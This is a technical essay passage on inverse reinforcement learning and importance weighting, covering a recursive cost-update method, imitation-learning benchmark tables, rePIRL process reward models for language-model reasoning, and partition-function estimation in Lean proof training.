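The second derivatives measure how quickly the gradient changes, and P accumulates them over all observations so far. The algorithm takes smaller steps where the loss curves upwards steeply. The fixed matrix Q stops P from shrinking to zero, so later observations still have an effect. The extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, has the same structure.

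Suppose there is one parameter, P starts at 0.01, Q is 0.0001, and the two gradients differ by 2. If the second derivatives differ by 10, P becomes 0.0092 and the parameter moves by 0.018. If they differ by −10, P becomes 0.0112 and the parameter moves by 0.022. But if they differ by −120, P becomes negative and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. This can happen because the curvature term is a difference between two curvatures, whereas in a Kalman filter it is never negative. The printed algorithm has no safeguard against a negative P.

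The matrix P also limits the size of the network. The cost network in the radar experiment has about 640 parameters, so P has about 410,000 entries. The peg-insertion cost from 2016 has 16,000 parameters, so P would have 256 million entries. The paper suggests approximations for larger networks but does not test them.

The samples come from model predictive path integral control, which developed from the path integral methods of 2010. At every time step, the controller simulates many short action sequences, weights them by their cost and moves its plan towards the best ones. The controller therefore still uses weighted sampling, although the cost update no longer does. It also needs a simulator, which the PR2 experiments did not.

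In the experiments on standard control tasks, each method received the states from one expert trajectory of 150 or 200 steps. The scores for the four control tasks are fractions of the expert's reward, and the radar scores are totals of the true reward. All are averages over every training episode, so they depend on how quickly a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

| Method | CartPole | Mountain Car | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Radar |
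|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.71 | 153 |
| AIRL | 0.95 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.71 | 197 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 | 423 |
| ML-IRL | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.65 | – |
| Recursive method | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 925 |

The recursive method had the best average on every task in the table, although SQIL, a simpler imitation method, matched its score of 0.80 on Hopper. On Half-Cheetah, the older methods' scores varied too much between runs to rank them reliably.

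ML-IRL uses equal weights, as the recursive method does, but updates in batches. Its scores were close to those of guided cost learning, so dropping the weights made little difference by itself in these tests. The improvement more likely came from the new step sizes or from updating the controller after each observation. All the methods used the same kind of controller, but the older ones originally used other policy optimizers, so the table does not rank them in their original form.

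The experiments also scored the older methods on trajectories from a controller that optimized the cost after each round of training. They scored the recursive method on trajectories produced during training, while each new observation of the expert was still correcting the cost. The table therefore cannot rule out that the recursive method's score would drop if a new controller used the finished cost, as the PR2's pouring score did. This may not matter for a target that only has to anticipate the radar now.

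### Language models: rewards for reasoning steps

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In robotics terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Two difficulties from robotics disappear. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and there are no chance outcomes for the cost model to treat as choices. The language model also computes the probability of each token as it writes, so multiplying these probabilities gives the exact density of a whole solution.

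Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, used this setting to learn a process reward model, a network that scores every token of a solution. Such scores are useful because the usual training signal for mathematical problems, whether the final answer is right, gives no indication of which step went wrong. Their expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematical and 7,000 programming problems. They did not need the expert's token probabilities. The model in training supplies the background samples, and each has the familiar weight

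w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ),

with r for the total learned reward and π for the probability of the solution under the current policy.

These weights vary greatly for long texts because the small mismatches at each token multiply. Even a small difference in length can have a large effect. Suppose two wrong solutions both have a learned reward of zero and an average log probability of −0.8 per token. If one has 1,000 tokens and the other 1,010, their log weights are 800 and 808, so the longer solution counts about 3,000 times as much. The learned reward would have to offset this difference, but early in training it has not yet been fitted to do so.

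The number exp(800) is also too large for the standard floating-point format. Wu, Zhu and colleagues therefore compute log w and normalize the weights with a softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum over the batch. This prevents the overflow but leaves the ratio of 3,000 unchanged. The batch also mixes solutions to different problems, although each problem has its own partition function, so a problem that calls for long answers can reduce the weight given to the others.

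Wu, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm differs from guided cost learning in two further ways. First, the weights use the total reward, but the loss uses the average reward per token to discourage the policy from exploiting the reward. Second, a program checks the answer in every solution the policy writes. Correct solutions are added to the expert's, and only incorrect ones remain as background samples. The paper reports that this made training more stable and improved the final results.

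The second change alters what the loss measures. If the background samples are all failures, they never resemble the demonstrations, however well the policy imitates the expert. The loss can keep falling as the gap between correct and failed solutions widens, much as it did in 2016 when the background samples lacked low-cost trajectories. A very small learning rate and only two passes through the data limit this, but the learned reward is closer to a classifier of correct and incorrect reasoning than to an estimate of the expert's preferences.

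Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained two small models from the Qwen family. The policy's reward was answer correctness plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the process reward. The table gives the average percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on five mathematical and two programming tests. RLOO is the same reinforcement-learning method without the process reward, and PRIME learns a process reward without expert solutions.

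| Method | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The paper's text reports a 2.8-point gain over RLOO in mathematics for the smaller model, but the scores in its table differ by 1.8. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. rePIRL solved 10 per cent of them and RLOO 3.3 per cent, a difference of two problems. The average gain on the other four tests was half a point. The evidence is better for programming and for the larger model, which gained about 2.5 points even without AIME. Training the smaller model on mathematics took 13.3 hours with rePIRL and 9 hours with RLOO.

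The finished reward also passed a version of the test that the pouring cost failed. Wu, Zhu and colleagues froze the process reward model and used it to train a new policy on another set of mathematical problems, without checking any answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained on correct answers. It started from the same base model and worked in the same field, so the test shows reuse under fairly similar conditions. The reward's earlier training had also used checked answers, so the result doesn't show that expert solutions alone would have been enough.

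None of these results isolates the effect of the importance weights. PRIME's loss resembles rePIRL's without the weights, but PRIME also lacks the expert solutions. The ablations that Wu, Zhu and colleagues describe concern the base model, the expert data, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the treatment of correct solutions. A run with equal weights for all failed solutions would take little compute by comparison and would show whether such uneven weights help.

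### Four samples or 128

An experiment from December 2025 asked directly how accurately one has to estimate a partition function for a language model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, were not doing IRL. They had no demonstrations and learned no reward. Their aim was to train a model to write correct mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. For each problem x, the target distribution over proofs y is

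p(y) = π_base(y) v(y) / Z_x,

where π_base is the original model and v is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for any other. Z_x is then the probability that the original model solves the problem.

Their usual estimate samples four proofs from the policy being trained and averages the weights π_base(y) v(y) / π(y). For comparison, they also drew 128 proofs per problem from the original model in advance and used the fraction that were correct as the estimate. This took more computation but brought no clear advantage.

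The comparison changes both the sampler and the number of samples, and a better sampler can make up for a much smaller sample. Suppose the original model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. The estimate from 128 of its proofs then has a typical relative error of 27 per cent. If the trained policy solves the problem 70 per cent of the time and produces the correct proofs in the right proportions, the estimate from four of its proofs has a typical relative error of 33 per cent. Four proofs from the original model would be nearly useless, because about two times in three none would be correct.

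An inaccurate Z_x also does limited harm in this method. Z_x rescales the training signal for one problem, so an error makes that problem count too much or too little relative to the others. If all four proofs are wrong, they receive the same score, and the policy learns nothing from them whatever the value of Z_x. Estimating Z_x from the same four proofs also helps stabilize training, because the ratio p(y)/π(y) then cannot exceed 4. If Z_x is computed in advance, the ratio can be far larger for a correct proof that the policy rarely generates. Kruszewski and colleagues clip extreme values and report that in some settings training is unstable without clipping.

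The sensitivity to Z_x depends on a parameter α, which selects the measure of distance between policy and target. Near α = 1 the method minimizes D_KL(π ‖ p), as the controller in guided cost learning does. Near α = 0 it minimizes D_KL(p ‖ π), which penalizes a policy for missing any of the target's proofs. The training signal contains Z_x raised to the power α − 1. An estimate of Z_x that is wrong by a factor of two changes the signal by a factor of 1.7 when α is 0.25, but by less than 0.1 per cent when α is 0.999.

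Kruszewski and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 new problems, first with one attempt at each and then with 256:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |

With α close to 1, the model became more reliable but solved a net ten fewer of the 200 problems than the original model, even with many attempts. With α = 0.25, it solved four more than the original. The importance weights make the second choice possible because they supply the averages over the target that D_KL(p ‖ π) requires. The original model and the proof checker fix this target from the start, whereas in guided cost learning it kept changing with the cost, and a rough estimate of Z_x is enough here.
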